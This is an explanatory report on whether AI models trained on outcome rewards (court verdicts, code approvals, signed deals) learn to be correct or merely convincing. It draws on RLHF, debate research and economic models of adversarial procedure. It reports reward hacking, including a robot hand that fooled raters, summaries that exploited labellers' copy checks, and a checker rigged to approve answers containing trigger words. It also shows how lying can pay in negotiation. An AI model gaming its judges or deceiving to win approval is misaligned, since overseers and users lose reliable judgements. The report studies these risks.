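# Rewarding AI models for verdicts, approvals and deals: do they learn to be correct or to be convincing?

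## What does it mean to train a model on verdicts, approvals or deals?

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether somebody decided in an AI model's favour. For example, a court finds for the side whose brief the model wrote, a reviewer accepts its code, or a buyer signs the contract it negotiated. Developers use such signals because many valuable tasks have no answer key. Researchers have trained models on simulated negotiations and mock trials, and companies train models on their users' reactions. Like a human advocate, a model can win a decision by being right or by being convincing. The person deciding often cannot tell which happened, so a model trained only on the decision may learn to do either.

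The underlying technique is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat earns one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many attempts it repeats the switching that earned points more often, until the heater runs when the room is cold and stops when it is warm. With a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the action is usually a whole written answer, which receives a single score. Because that score doesn't show why the answer did well, training makes everything about a high-scoring answer somewhat more likely, including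 its length and confident tone as well as its facts and reasoning.

### Rewards with and without an answer key

For some tasks, the reward takes almost no effort to compute. Lambert's example is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short script finds the model's final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For a programming task, the script runs the model's code against a set of tests. Mathematics and programming are largely verifiable domains, which means a machine can check whether an answer is correct. Much of the progress of recent reasoning models came from training on these domains.

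Automatic checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit, four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In another, for 28.5% of sampled software tasks, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. But an engineer can find and repair these faults, because a correct answer exists to compare against.

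Lambert's contrasting example is an explanation of opportunity cost, which no script can score. Somebody has to judge whether it is clear, accurate and complete. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), most real-world tasks are of this kind. The standard way to train a model on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare or rate the model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the original model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the original model more likely to produce answers that score highly.

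Developers use a reward model because people read too slowly to judge every attempt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise articles. They collected about 60,000 human choices of the best of four texts and used them to train a reward model, which scored two million attempts. People often disagreed about which text was best. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25%, and with their hired labellers on only 46% of the summarisation questions. The trained model became what they called a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people. One explanation the researchers offered is that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to make sure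 a summary was accurate, in which case the model had learned to satisfy that check.

A reward model learns from approval and has no access to the ground truth, meaning the correct answer whether or not anyone can know it. Casper, Davies and colleagues point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that a model can therefore exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. They cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The human raters saw only a flat picture, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object. Raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure is known as reward hacking. Lambert notes that when raters compare two answers, both may be wrong and the preferred one only less so.

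### Verdicts, approvals and deals

In this report, the judge is the person or program whose decision produces the reward, such as a juror, a code reviewer, a customer, a counterpart in a negotiation or another model. An advocate is a person or model that tries to get a favorable decision from the judge. Cases differ a good deal in what the judge claims about the world by making that decision.

A verdict is a judgment about facts, such as whether the defendant fired the shot, so a jury that convicts an innocent person has made an error even if nobody ever discovers it. Training a model to win verdicts is different from training it to predict them. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes one version of training in which a model received ten points for correctly predicting a court's final order and nothing otherwise. The court had already ruled, so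 even a persuasive answer could not change the order. A model rewarded for winning a case argues before the verdict is decided, so its arguments can affect the outcome.

To approve a piece of work is to claim that it is good. Part of that claim may be checkable, such as whether the program runs or the citation exists, and part may be a matter of taste. Approval is also the outcome reward already in commercial use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the paper's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The retrained model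 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor has since trained its coding agent, Composer, on live reactions as well, and reports that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures are encouraging for a product, but they are evidence of correctness only to the extent that programmers notice bad code.

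A deal has no correct result. If a used car sells for $9,000 when it might have sold for $9,500, nobody has made a factual error. But statements made during the negotiation can be true or false, such as a seller's claim that the car was never in a crash. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to a third person. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* explains that, under the official comment on the rule, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept ordinarily do not count as statements of fact. A lawyer who says "My client will not go below $9,000" is therefore engaged in conventional bluffing, even if the client would accept less, while a lawyer who lies about the crash breaks the rule. A reward that depends only on whether the deal is signed does not distinguish between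 the two statements.

### Who picks the side, and who gathers the evidence

Some experiments assign the model a side to argue. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model arguing alone before a judge was assigned the correct side half of the time and was rewarded in training for arguing either side well. In most practical uses, the model chooses what to defend, such as its answer to a question or a program it wrote. More recent designs often combine the two arrangements. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the first model picked its position in one version of the debate, and the second was assigned the opposite one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer committed to its own answer before a critic responded.

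Whether an advocate chooses its answer or is assigned one also affects how well the judge does. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the two arrangements using lone advocates. Judges did about equally well in both when the advocate argued for a correct answer. When it argued for a wrong answer, they did worse if the advocate had chosen that answer itself. One likely reason is that a capable model picks wrong answers that are plausible, whereas an assigned wrong answer may be easy to see through.

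Legal systems also differ over who gathers the evidence. In adversarial procedure, typical of common-law countries such as England and the United States, the opposing parties investigate the case, call witnesses and cross-examine each other's, and a passive judge or jury decides based on what the parties present. In inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe and Latin America, the judge directs the inquiry, questions witnesses and can order further evidence. France's investigating judges, for example, must look for evidence both for and against the suspect. Real systems mix the two. Investigating judges handle only a small minority of French criminal cases, and the serious cases they handle still end in a trial where prosecution and defence contest the charge.

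The same contrast applies to training models. A rater who reads an answer and scores it is like a passive judge who hears only one advocate. This arrangement is weaker than a trial because nobody argues the other side. A rater who runs the code or opens the cited source does part of an inquisitorial judge's work.

### What a favourable decision pays for

A small formula shows how correctness and persuasion compete. Suppose that a model's answer is right with probability q. The judge accepts right answers at rate a1 and wrong answers at rate a0, the false-approval rate. If acceptance pays one point and rejection pays nothing, then

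expected reward = q·a1 + (1 − q)·a0

If a model is right half of the time (q = 0.5) and the judge accepts 90% of right answers (a1 = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (a0 = 0.3), the expected reward is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. If the model becomes ten percentage points more accurate, the reward rises by 0.06, to 0.66. If its accuracy stays the same but its wrong answers become more convincing, so that the judge accepts 50% of them, the reward rises by 0.10, to 0.70. A ten-point gain in accuracy would then add only 0.04, because the judge is less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

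Comparing ten points with twenty is a choice that favours persuasion. Point for point, accuracy adds slightly more reward at the start of this example. Each point of accuracy raises the average reward by the difference between the two acceptance rates, a1 − a0, which is 0.6. Each point of false approval raises it by the share of answers that are wrong, 1 − q, which is 0.5. Persuasion is the easier route if the effort needed to gain one point of accuracy would instead add more than 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 points of false approval. Once the false-approval rate has reached 50%, that threshold drops to 0.8. Gains in accuracy raise the threshold, because they leave fewer wrong answers that persuasion could get approved. Other things equal, training that starts along one route therefore tends to continue along it.

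The threshold varies widely with the question and the judge. The table shows how many points of false approval are worth one point of accuracy, for a judge who accepts 90% of right answers.

| Model's accuracy | Discerning judge (a0 = 0.1) | Judge in the example (a0 = 0.3) | Lenient judge (a0 = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (q = 0.9) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Middling questions (q = 0.5) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
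| Hard questions (q = 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

On easy questions with a discerning judge, improving persuasion is worthwhile only if it takes at most an eighth of the effort of improving accuracy. But when the questions are hard and the judge is lenient, accuracy is worth improving only if that takes less than half the effort of improving persuasion. In practice, improving accuracy probably takes more effort, since hard questions are those on which accuracy is difficult to improve. This is uncomfortable because developers have no automatic check to fall back on when questions are hard and judges are unsure.

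The formula applies to several of the cases above. When a coin toss assigns the side, q stays at 0.5 whatever the model does, so the model can increase its reward only by being more convincing. That isn't necessarily bad, since a clearer explanation raises a1, and a judge who accepts more right answers is a better judge. The problem is that some skills also raise a0, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers. The formula also applies to Cursor's 25% threshold. If programmers accepted 30% of wrong suggestions, as the judge in the example does, even a suggestion certain to be wrong would exceed the threshold, and the model would never gain by staying silent.

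For a deal, q can only describe the statements made during the negotiation, and a1 − a0 may be negative. Suppose buyers sign 40% of the time when the seller admits the crash and 70% of the time when the seller denies it. Then a1 − a0 is −0.3, and the seller closes fewer deals as it becomes more honest. Jurors and reviewers try to accept what is right, but the other party to a deal wants a good bargain, and a flattering lie can look more like one than the truth does.

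If the judge's error rates stay fixed, the sign of a1 − a0 determines whether training favours right or wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a common training method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge approves all wrong answers at the same rate, false approvals only slow learning as long as a1 − a0 is positive, and right answers eventually replace wrong ones. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero the wrong answers take over. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python code and corrupted its rewards by set amounts, accuracy rose when a1 − a0 was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. Other results broadly agree. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still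 improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, although a different model collapsed with only 30% reversed.

Human judges, and most automated ones, accept some wrong answers more often than others because some are more convincing. When a model cannot yet answer a question, all its attempts are wrong, so training can only favor the ones that look more acceptable. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it again.

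In the clearest demonstration in their survey, Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it approved wrong answers containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python" anywhere in the answer, the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because it earned too little reward compared with solving the problem. The size of the loss depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it before training. The model did not need to plan to deceive the checker. Triggers that work on human judges are likely to be less crude than a single word, and closer to the copied sentences that may have reassured the labellers of Ziegler and colleagues.

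## In theory, when does winning an argument require being right?

In the formula above, the judge accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate. But a judge who knows that an advocate wants to win can also ask why the advocate showed her this piece of evidence and not another. Economists have studied this reasoning since the 1980s, mostly with courts, regulators and sellers in mind. They treat the exchange as a game and look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In some of these games the judge learns the truth even though every advocate cares only about winning, while in others she makes predictable mistakes. Much depends on whether advocates can fake evidence or only withhold it.

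### Why silence gives a party away

Suppose a company sells a product whose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The company knows the quality and holds a certificate that proves it. It can show or hide the certificate but cannot alter it, so the certificate is verifiable evidence. A buyer, who is the judge here, pays a price equal to the quality she expects on average, so the company wants her estimate to be as high as possible.

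If companies of every quality hid their certificates, the buyer would expect a quality of 2.5. A company with quality 4 would then gain 1.5 by showing its certificate, and a company with quality 3 would gain 0.5, so both would show it. Only companies with quality 1 or 2 would stay silent. A buyer who realises this lowers her estimate for a silent company to 1.5. A company with quality 2 then gains by showing its certificate too, so only companies with quality 1 stay silent.

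Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't require four levels. In any silent group whose members differ, the best member is better than the group's average and gains by leaving. A single self-interested party therefore reveals everything, even with nobody arguing the other side. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used games of this kind to examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what the party wants.

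That is a lot to ask of a judge. Suppose the buyer is naive and values every silent company at 2.5, the average of all four levels. Companies with quality 3 or 4 still show their certificates. Those with quality 1 or 2 stay silent and receive 2.5, so the buyer overpays by 1.5 for quality 1 and by 0.5 for quality 2, even though nobody has told her anything false. A second advocate who also wanted a high estimate wouldn't help, because they would stay silent in the same cases. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

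Even a sophisticated judge has trouble when a party may be silent because it has no evidence. Suppose that half of all companies, whatever their quality, have no certificate. The buyer then can't assume that every silent company is the worst. In equilibrium she values a silent company at about 2.17, the average over companies without a certificate and those hiding a quality of 1 or 2. A company of quality 2 therefore does better by hiding its certificate than by showing it. If only one company in ten lacked a certificate, she would value a silent company at about 1.46, and companies of quality 2 would show their certificates again. A party gains less by withholding evidence when the judge has better grounds for thinking that the party has it.

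Approvals and verdicts raise a further difficulty because they are all-or-nothing. A company that only needs to pass has no reason to look better than that, unlike one that earns more whenever the buyer's estimate rises. Suppose a reviewer approves any product with an expected quality of at least 3, and companies may make true but vague statements such as "the quality is at least 2". If companies with quality 2, 3 and 4 all make that statement, the expected quality is exactly 3 and the reviewer approves them all. Companies with quality 3 or 4 gain nothing by being more precise, so those with quality 2 pass too. The reviewer therefore approves one of the two substandard levels, a false-approval rate of 50%, even though the statement is true and her arithmetic is correct.

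The judge could prevent this by reading every vague statement as the worst case it allows. Quality 3 would then pass only with proof that it is a 3, and quality 2 would fail. So a judge needs a policy of holding vagueness against whoever could have been precise, because correct averaging is not enough.

### What an opponent adds

The naive buyer could also get evidence from a rival who holds the same certificate and wants her estimate to be as low as possible. The company shows the certificate if the quality is 3 or 4, and the rival shows it if the quality is 1 or 2. The buyer then learns the truth every time without having to infer anything from silence.

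Her starting estimate need not be sensible. If she valued silence at 3.7, the company would show a 4 and the rival would show anything lower. If she valued it at 1.2, the rival would show a 1 and the company would show anything higher. Sufficiently opposed interests can therefore relax the demands that Milgrom and Roberts identified, because the judge needs less prior knowledge of the subject and less skill at working out why a party has said nothing. She still has to be able to read the certificate. An opponent also solves the problem of the vague statement, since a rival who wants the product rejected will prove that it is only a 2.

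The general condition is that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known, as *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises it. The paper also shows that rivalry alone doesn't guarantee this. In its example, two drug companies compete for the same patients. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company decides whether to let patients find out if its drug works for them. The table gives the share of all patients who buy each drug.

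| | Company B reveals nothing | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A reveals nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| Company A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Whatever B does, A sells more by revealing nothing. Revealing wins over some cautious patients, but it loses four-fifths of the less cautious ones, who learn that A's drug doesn't work for them and choose B's. The same holds for B, so both stay silent and together sell to half of the patients. If they colluded, they would both reveal and together sell to 68%, so competition leaves the patients worse informed.

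The result reverses if each company can also test its competitor's drug. Each then gains by exposing the other's failures, and patients can learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness, which requires that, whatever the others reveal, each party can on its own bring about any feasible result that is more informative. Competition is guaranteed never to reveal less than collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if this condition holds. Two sellers who each praise their own product do not meet it, but two litigants who can obtain the same documents and question the same witnesses come closer.

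The theorem also assumes that evidence is free, that the parties speak at the same time and that neither can drown out the other with useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that if the parties take turns, each may withhold something it wants the judge to know, for fear that the other will respond by revealing more. The assumption that neither party can drown out the other seems the least safe for a human judge, since a reader with limited time may never reach the page that matters.

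### Who should look for the evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the parties already have the evidence, but in practice somebody has to find it. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996) compares an inquisitorial procedure, in which the arbitrator investigates alone, with an adversarial one, in which she relies on what two self-interested parties choose to report. The parties can withhold evidence but not misrepresent it. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator's own investigation leaves her as well informed, on average, as the parties are. It is better because each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before.

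In a simplified example, two parties dispute a yes-or-no question, and each is equally likely to be right. The plaintiff finds conclusive proof of the truth 80% of the time and the defendant 40% of the time. An arbitrator working alone finds it 60% of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise tosses a coin, so she is right in 80% of cases. If she relies on the parties instead, each shows its proof only when the proof helps its own side. When neither shows anything, she rules against the plaintiff, who would probably have found proof if the claim were true. Defendants who are right then always win, and plaintiffs who are right win 80% of the time, so the arbitrator is right in 90% of cases, compared with 80% when she works alone.

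In this simplified version, the gain comes entirely from the arbitrator knowing which party is more likely to find proof when it is in the right. If both parties found proof 60% of the time, silence from both would be uninformative, and both procedures would be right in 80% of cases. If the parties differed but the arbitrator didn't know it, she would toss a coin whenever both were silent. She would still be right in 80% of cases, but plaintiffs in the right would lose 10% of the time and defendants in the right 30%, because defendants are worse at finding proof. Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that Shin compares a procedure with two independent chances to learn something to a procedure with one, so the advantage isn't due to conflict alone.

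Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a different argument for party control, based on the effort of searching. Their investigators' pay depends only on the decision, so it is an outcome reward in the sense used here, and nobody can observe how hard they work. Suppose a committee can raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone, and hires one neutral investigator to look for reasons on both sides. If she finds a strong reason to raise it and an equally strong reason to cut it, they cancel out and the committee leaves the budget alone, just as it would if she had found nothing. Pay tied to the decision therefore can't reward her for finding both, and once she has found one reason she is better off not finding the other.

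Two advocates with opposite assignments don't have this problem, because each is rewarded when the decision goes its way and so has a motive to search. Dewatripont and Tirole showed that hiring opposed advocates either produces more information than hiring one unbiased agent or leaves the agents with less pay beyond what their effort requires. *Partisan Advocates*, which later extended their work, finds that agents who already care about the outcome cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues one side.

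This supports outcome rewards, because rewarding only the decision can motivate a search for the truth, as long as someone else has an equal motive to search for evidence for the opposite decision.

However, motivated searchers don't bring back a fair sample. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that sees only each party's most favourable piece of evidence with an investigator who averages a sample. Suppose five documents put the damages at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 thousand dollars. The investigator's average is 4. The plaintiff submits the document with the highest figure and the defendant the one with the lowest, so a court that splits the difference awards 6.5, although four of the five documents put the damages at 3 or less. When the figures are evenly balanced, such as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, both methods give 4.

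The two most extreme pieces of evidence can even be a better guide than the average of all the evidence. If ten documents each give a figure drawn at random from a range in which every value is equally likely, the midpoint between the lowest and highest figures estimates the centre of the range with a typical error about a third smaller than that of the average. Kobayashi and Froeb concluded that neither competing parties nor an idealised investigator is always better. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral. The investigator does better when the evidence is lopsided and includes a few extreme values.

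Advocates can also compete over how to interpret evidence that everyone has seen. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, modelled a court that must choose between the two sides' interpretations. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, both sides offer the interpretation that fits best, because an opponent would beat any exaggeration with something more plausible. If the court sometimes errs, both sides exaggerate, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for a larger award if they win.

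In their worked example, the best reading of the evidence puts the damages at 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and wins 43% of the time, and the defendant claims 0.253 and wins the rest. The average award is 0.362, which is slightly too high. This bias favours the side with the weaker evidence and the more extreme claim, and that side's best strategy is also to argue that the evidence is not very informative. Each individual award is much further from the best reading than the average is, because the court picks one of the two claims. The bias and the exaggeration shrink as the court gets better at telling the interpretations apart or as the amount of evidence grows.

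### When parties can falsify

Most evidence is easier to alter than the certificate in the first example. Witnesses can shade their accounts, and an expert may defend a stretched conclusion for a higher fee. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) assumes that parties can misstate the damages at a cost that rises with the square of the misstatement. If the true figure is x and a party claims r, the cost is κ(r − x)², where κ (kappa) measures how hard it is to fake evidence.

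A plaintiff testifies alone before a judge who expects exaggeration and subtracts a fixed amount from any claim. Each extra dollar claimed raises the award by a dollar, so the plaintiff keeps exaggerating until the next dollar of exaggeration costs a dollar. That happens when 2κ(r − x) = 1, or r − x = 1/(2κ). With figures in thousands of dollars and κ = 0.05, the exaggeration is 10. If the true damages are 50, the plaintiff claims 60, the judge subtracts 10 and the award is correct. The plaintiff has spent 5 on falsification without deceiving anybody, but can't stop exaggerating, because the judge would cut an honest claim of 50 to 40.

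Hearing both sides makes this less wasteful. The judge corrects each claim and takes the average, so an extra dollar claimed now moves the award by only 50 cents. Each party therefore exaggerates by 1/(4κ), half as much as before. The plaintiff claims 55, the defendant claims 45, and their combined spending on falsification falls from 5 to 2.5. The award is still 50.

Emons and Fluet found that when the parties can choose whether to testify, they never both do. If testifying has a fixed cost of 5 and the judge initially expects damages of 50, both stay silent when the true figure is between 45 and 55, and she awards 50. Outside that range, the party favoured by the facts testifies and exaggerates, but the judge still works out the true figure. She therefore makes only small errors, which are not worth the cost of testifying to correct.

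All this depends on the judge knowing how easily a party can falsify evidence. Suppose she expects an exaggeration of 10, but the plaintiff has found a way to fake evidence at half the cost. The plaintiff exaggerates by 20, she subtracts 10, and the award is 10 too high. An advocate therefore gains when its skill at falsification improves faster than the judge realises.

Yes-or-no decisions are harder to protect from misreporting than graded awards. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) models two parties who know the truth and want opposite decisions, where a larger lie does more harm to the party telling it. Take a regulator who should approve a drug if its net benefit is above zero. The maker wants approval and a competitor wants rejection. Suppose the regulator expected both to tell the truth, but received one report slightly above zero and one slightly below. She would have to side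 with one of them, and that party could win the closest cases with a tiny lie that does it little harm. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both parties always to tell the truth, and Vaccari proves that some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium.

In some equilibria the regulator still always decides correctly, but these depend on strange beliefs. In one, she would reject a drug even if both parties, including the one that wants it rejected, reported the same positive benefit. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, both parties tell the truth when the case is clear and mix truth with lies when it is close. If the parties are evenly matched, the regulator does best to side with whichever party makes the more extreme report.

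Suppose that winning is worth 100 to each party and that a lie of size L reduces the liar's payoff by L², so no lie larger than 10 is worth telling. Solving Vaccari's equilibrium for these values shows that both parties tell the truth whenever the benefit is at least 5 away from zero. At a distance of 2.5, the regulator errs about 18% of the time, and very close to zero she is right only slightly more than half the time. If cases are spread evenly across the contested range, from −5 to 5, she gets 20% of them wrong. Dividing the loss from lying by four, or multiplying the value of winning by four, doubles the width of that range.

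The result differs from the damages case because the regulator can only approve or reject. A judge who can award any amount can subtract the expected exaggeration, but the regulator faces parties who lie unpredictably around a single threshold. Vaccari concludes that the inquisitorial procedure can be better when parties can falsify evidence, because an investigator with a sufficiently reliable source of her own makes fewer errors than the regulator. Shin had warned that the case for the adversarial procedure might depend on evidence being verifiable.

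### When effort decides the case

The opposite extreme from the certificate is a trial in which evidence plays no separate role and the side that puts in more effort usually wins. Economists following Gordon Tullock model litigation as an auction in which both bidders pay, win or lose. The parties compete for a stake δ (delta), and the bigger spender wins, except that the party in the right has a head start θ (theta) and wins even if it spends up to θ less. The head start represents the weight the judge gives to her own findings, so a larger θ means a more inquisitorial system.

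Neither party can settle on a fixed budget, because the other would either narrowly outbid it or give up, so in equilibrium both choose at random. Each party spends nothing with probability t = θ/δ, the head start as a share of the stake. Otherwise, each picks an amount uniformly at random, between θ and δ for the party in the wrong and between 0 and δ − θ for the party in the right.

The chance that the right side wins is a calculation from these strategies. With probability t the party in the wrong gives up, and the party in the right wins. With probability (1 − t)² both spend, and once the head start has been added the contest is even, so the party in the right wins half of the time. In the remaining cases only the party in the wrong spends, and it wins. Adding these up gives

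chance that the right side wins = t + (1 − t)²/2 = (1 + t²)/2

On average, the party in the right spends δ(1 − t)²/2 and the party in the wrong spends δ(1 − t²)/2, for a total of δ(1 − t). For a stake of $100,000, the results are as follows.

| Head start as a share of the stake (t) | Right side wins | Right side spends | Wrong side spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
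| 0.5 | 62.5% | $12,500 | $37,500 | $50,000 |
| 1 | 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With no head start for the party in the right, the two parties together spend the whole stake, and each is equally likely to win. A head start worth half the stake (t = 0.5) halves the spending but adds only 12.5 percentage points of accuracy. Raising the head start to the full stake adds the remaining 37.5. The first half adds so little because a moderate disadvantage doesn't make the party in the wrong give up. That party often spends more to make up the gap, and at t = 0.5 it spends three times as much as its opponent. A reward for winning can therefore draw the most effort from the side with the worse case.

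The model can't show whether inquisitorial judges are more accurate, because it assumes that their findings always favour the party in the right. If an investigating judge were sometimes mistaken, the head start would sometimes go to the wrong side. The calculation does show how large an advantage the truth must have before winning becomes good evidence of being right, and that a small advantage barely helps.

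### The conditions for winning to track the truth

Across the models, four conditions help ensure that winning requires being right: evidence that is hard to fake, parties with opposed interests, a sceptical judge and comparable resources. The models differ in how far one condition can make up for the lack of another. If nobody can falsify the evidence, a sceptical judge can do without an opponent, and an opponent can make up for a naive judge. If the parties can falsify evidence, the judge must be sceptical even when there is an opponent, because she has to know how much to discount each side's claims.

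The higher the stakes, the harder evidence must be to fake. A forgery that isn't worth the trouble in a dispute over $1,000 may be worth it in a dispute over $1 million. The parties' interests must also be opposed on the point in question, and the opponent must have access to the evidence, as the drug companies show. Debate between AI models is an attempt to supply such an opponent. On scepticism, the theory assumes that judges reason correctly about silence and exaggeration. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption.

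Unequal resources distort awards even when all the evidence is genuine. Suppose that documents are equally likely to put the damages anywhere between $0 and $100,000, and that the court again awards the midpoint of the two most extreme. If each side searches through nine documents, the plaintiff's best one averages $90,000 and the defendant's $10,000, for an average award of $50,000. If the plaintiff can afford to search 19 and the defendant only four, the averages are $95,000 and $20,000, and the award rises to $57,500. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that the inquisitorial one may still be better because the state controls all the spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, a party's wealth largely determines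 how much it can investigate. A judge could correct for the difference if she knew how many documents each side had searched, but the side that searched more has no reason to tell her.

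## Do adversarial procedures find the truth in laboratory experiments?

A real court's mistakes are hard to count because often nobody knows for certain who was right. In a laboratory, researchers write the case themselves, so they can build in a right answer and change who gathers the evidence while keeping everything else the same. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since the early 1970s, mostly with students as judges and advocates.

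### How people treat silence

The unravelling argument requires a judge who assumes the worst about a party that stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this. In the experiment, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should show it, so a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

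Senders showed high numbers but often hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. On average, senders predicted these guesses accurately. The two mistakes support each other, because a sender gains by hiding a low number as long as receivers guess too high.

Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what senders had hidden. Many judges never get this feedback. A reviewer who approves a report, for example, rarely finds out what its writer left out. Real judges are therefore probably more like the naive buyer of the previous section than the sophisticated one, which strengthens the case for letting them also hear from the sender's opponent.

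### One speaker or two

Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, asked whether hearing the two sides from different people protects judges from their own expectations. College students acted as judges and decided whether a man who fought back when attacked in a tavern had used more force than self-defence allows. The researchers wrote 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was lawful and half that it was not. Half of the students first heard about a series of cases in which this kind of action had usually been unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. Some students then heard all 50 statements from one person, while others heard the damaging ones from a prosecutor and the favourable ones from a defence lawyer.

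The number of speakers did not significantly affect the verdict among students who had not been led to expect guilt. Students who did expect guilt were significantly more likely to vote to convict after hearing a single speaker. The gap was widest partway through, when students had heard only the damaging statements. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the research in 1977, suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them but are less wary of a speaker who seems neutral.

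In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the legal scholar Damaska accepted these results but denied that they show anything about finding the truth. The experiment had no ground truth. With 25 statements on each side, nobody could say whether the force was lawful, so the students who resisted their expectation may have been the ones who got it wrong. The even split also gave the expectation unusual influence, since the students had little else to decide by.

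Damaska also objected to the procedures themselves. The students never had to decide whether a witness was lying or mistaken, because they were supposed to take every statement as true. Damaska thought this was more like hearing closing arguments than evidence. Worse, the version meant to represent inquisitorial procedure had no inquisitorial judge. In both versions, the students listened without questioning anybody.

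Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and show the film to people who would then serve as witnesses. Some judges would do the questioning themselves, and others would listen while two lawyers examined and cross-examined the witnesses. Each judge would then list what had happened, and the researchers would check the list against the film. The 1972 experiment had no such check, so it supports only the narrow claim that in a close case two speakers can help a judge resist an expectation of guilt.

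### Advocates who earn more by winning

The same team then studied the lawyers rather than the judges. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students investigate a similar brawl by buying facts, each costing more than the last. They told half the students to serve a client and said that their earnings would depend partly on winning the verdict, which is an outcome reward. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and said that the verdict would not affect their earnings. They also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

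In this experiment, advocates who wanted to win searched harder, as supporters of the adversarial procedure expect, but only when the evidence was against them. When just a quarter of the facts were favourable, students serving a client bought 26 facts on average and students serving the court bought about 20. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, there was no significant difference. The number of different facts that reached the judge was about the same under every arrangement, between 18 and 20.

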